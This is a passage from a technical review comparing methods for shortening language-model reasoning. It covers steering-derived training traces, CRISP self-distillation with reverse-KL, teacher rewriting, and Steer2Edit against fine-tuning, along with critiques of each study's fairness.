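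Steering can also reduce the number of tokens needed to generate training data. Vitenko generated two steered traces per question, then two ordinary ones only if both steered answers were wrong. This produced a correct trace for 99.75% of the questions and used 29.5% fewer tokens per accepted example than generating only ordinary traces. Both methods need an answer key.

### Black-box sources that Vitenko did not try

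Vitenko found that steered traces work better in fine-tuning than the shortest of four natural traces. They may not work better than other short traces, because no student was trained on traces written with a concise prompt, under a word ban or with early exit. The natural traces also came from a single round of sampling.

Lorup's much larger saving suggests that selection can work when it is stricter. The 8,000-token limit was half of Qwen3.5-9B's average of 16,000 on the development questions, so it excluded many ordinary traces before Lorup chose the shortest. The second round then selected traces from a model that had already become briefer. Lorup also sampled the Qwen3.5 models at a temperature of 1.0, while Vitenko used 0.6, and the higher temperature may have produced more varied traces to choose from. The models and training problems also differed, so the cause remains uncertain.

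A concise prompt is the most obvious missing source, and *CRISP* (2026) shows that a model can learn from one. CRISP uses two copies of the same model. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher also sees an instruction to be concise. The student writes a trace, and at every token, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

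Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the student's probability for each possible next token and q is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives "Wait" and "So" a 50% chance each, and the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.5 log 5 + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or 0.51. It is zero when the two agree. Because the student trains on its own writing, CRISP avoids the mismatch that affects fixed traces, and it needs no correct answers.

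CRISP shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 by 32% to 57% while preserving accuracy. The steered student's 33% reduction on Qwen3-8B is at the low end of that range, although the test questions and settings differed. On AIME 2024, CRISP shortened the 14B model's reasoning by 38%, and accuracy stayed within about one point. Accuracy fell modestly on AIME 2025.

These savings are larger than the 16% to 17% that a concise prompt achieved on the same two models in the CGRS tests. This is probably partly because CRISP regularly copies the student's weights into the teacher, so each new teacher is already briefer before the instruction shortens its traces further. Part of CRISP's reported 3.3-point accuracy gain on MATH-500 may come from better answer formatting or from more traces finishing within the limit. The unmodified 14B model's score of 93.0% seems low, since Vitenko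 measured 97.7% for the smaller 8B model on other MATH questions.

In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student writes a trace and a larger teacher model rewrites it more briefly without adding a new solution. The student then learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on the rewritten trace. Unlike training on the teacher's own solutions, this keeps the student's line of reasoning.

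No published experiment compares the results of training the same model on equal numbers of steered, prompted and rewritten traces. Such a test would show whether steering has special value as a source of training data or is just one of several ways to get shorter traces.

### Steer2Edit against fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit, which turns a steering vector into weight edits, with fine-tuning all the weights and with LoRA at rank 1, the smallest possible rank. Both fine-tuning baselines were trained on the shortest 5% of GSM8K traces, which had also helped to define the steering vector.

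Full fine-tuning shortened reasoning about as much as activation steering did at the same accuracy, while rank-1 LoRA had little effect. Steer2Edit had a better trade-off between length and accuracy than either. Sun and colleagues report these results as plotted curves. They attribute the weakness of full fine-tuning to broad changes in how the model responds.

This data suits a steering vector better than it suits fine-tuning, although using the same data for every method is fair in one sense. Sun and colleagues took the shortest traces from the whole pool instead of the shortest for each question, so the examples probably came mostly from easy problems. GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, which would leave fewer than 400 traces if the model answered each one once. Sun and colleagues describe no check that the answers were correct. Computing a vector only requires averaging over such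 examples, whereas a fine-tuned model has to learn from them how to reason briefly on graduate-level science.

Tuning was probably unequal as well. Steer2Edit's settings came from a large search, but for the fine-tuned models Sun and colleagues report only standard training with comparable budgets, with no search over learning rates or training lengths. Rank 1 is also very restrictive for LoRA. Du and colleagues used rank 8, and Vitenko used rank 64.

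Sun and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning's limitations are most evident with such small data sets, which is consistent with fine-tuning's failure on the halt vector's 24 problems. With thousands of training questions, a fair test of Steer2Edit would also compare it with CRISP, Lorup's recipe and DPO on natural traces.
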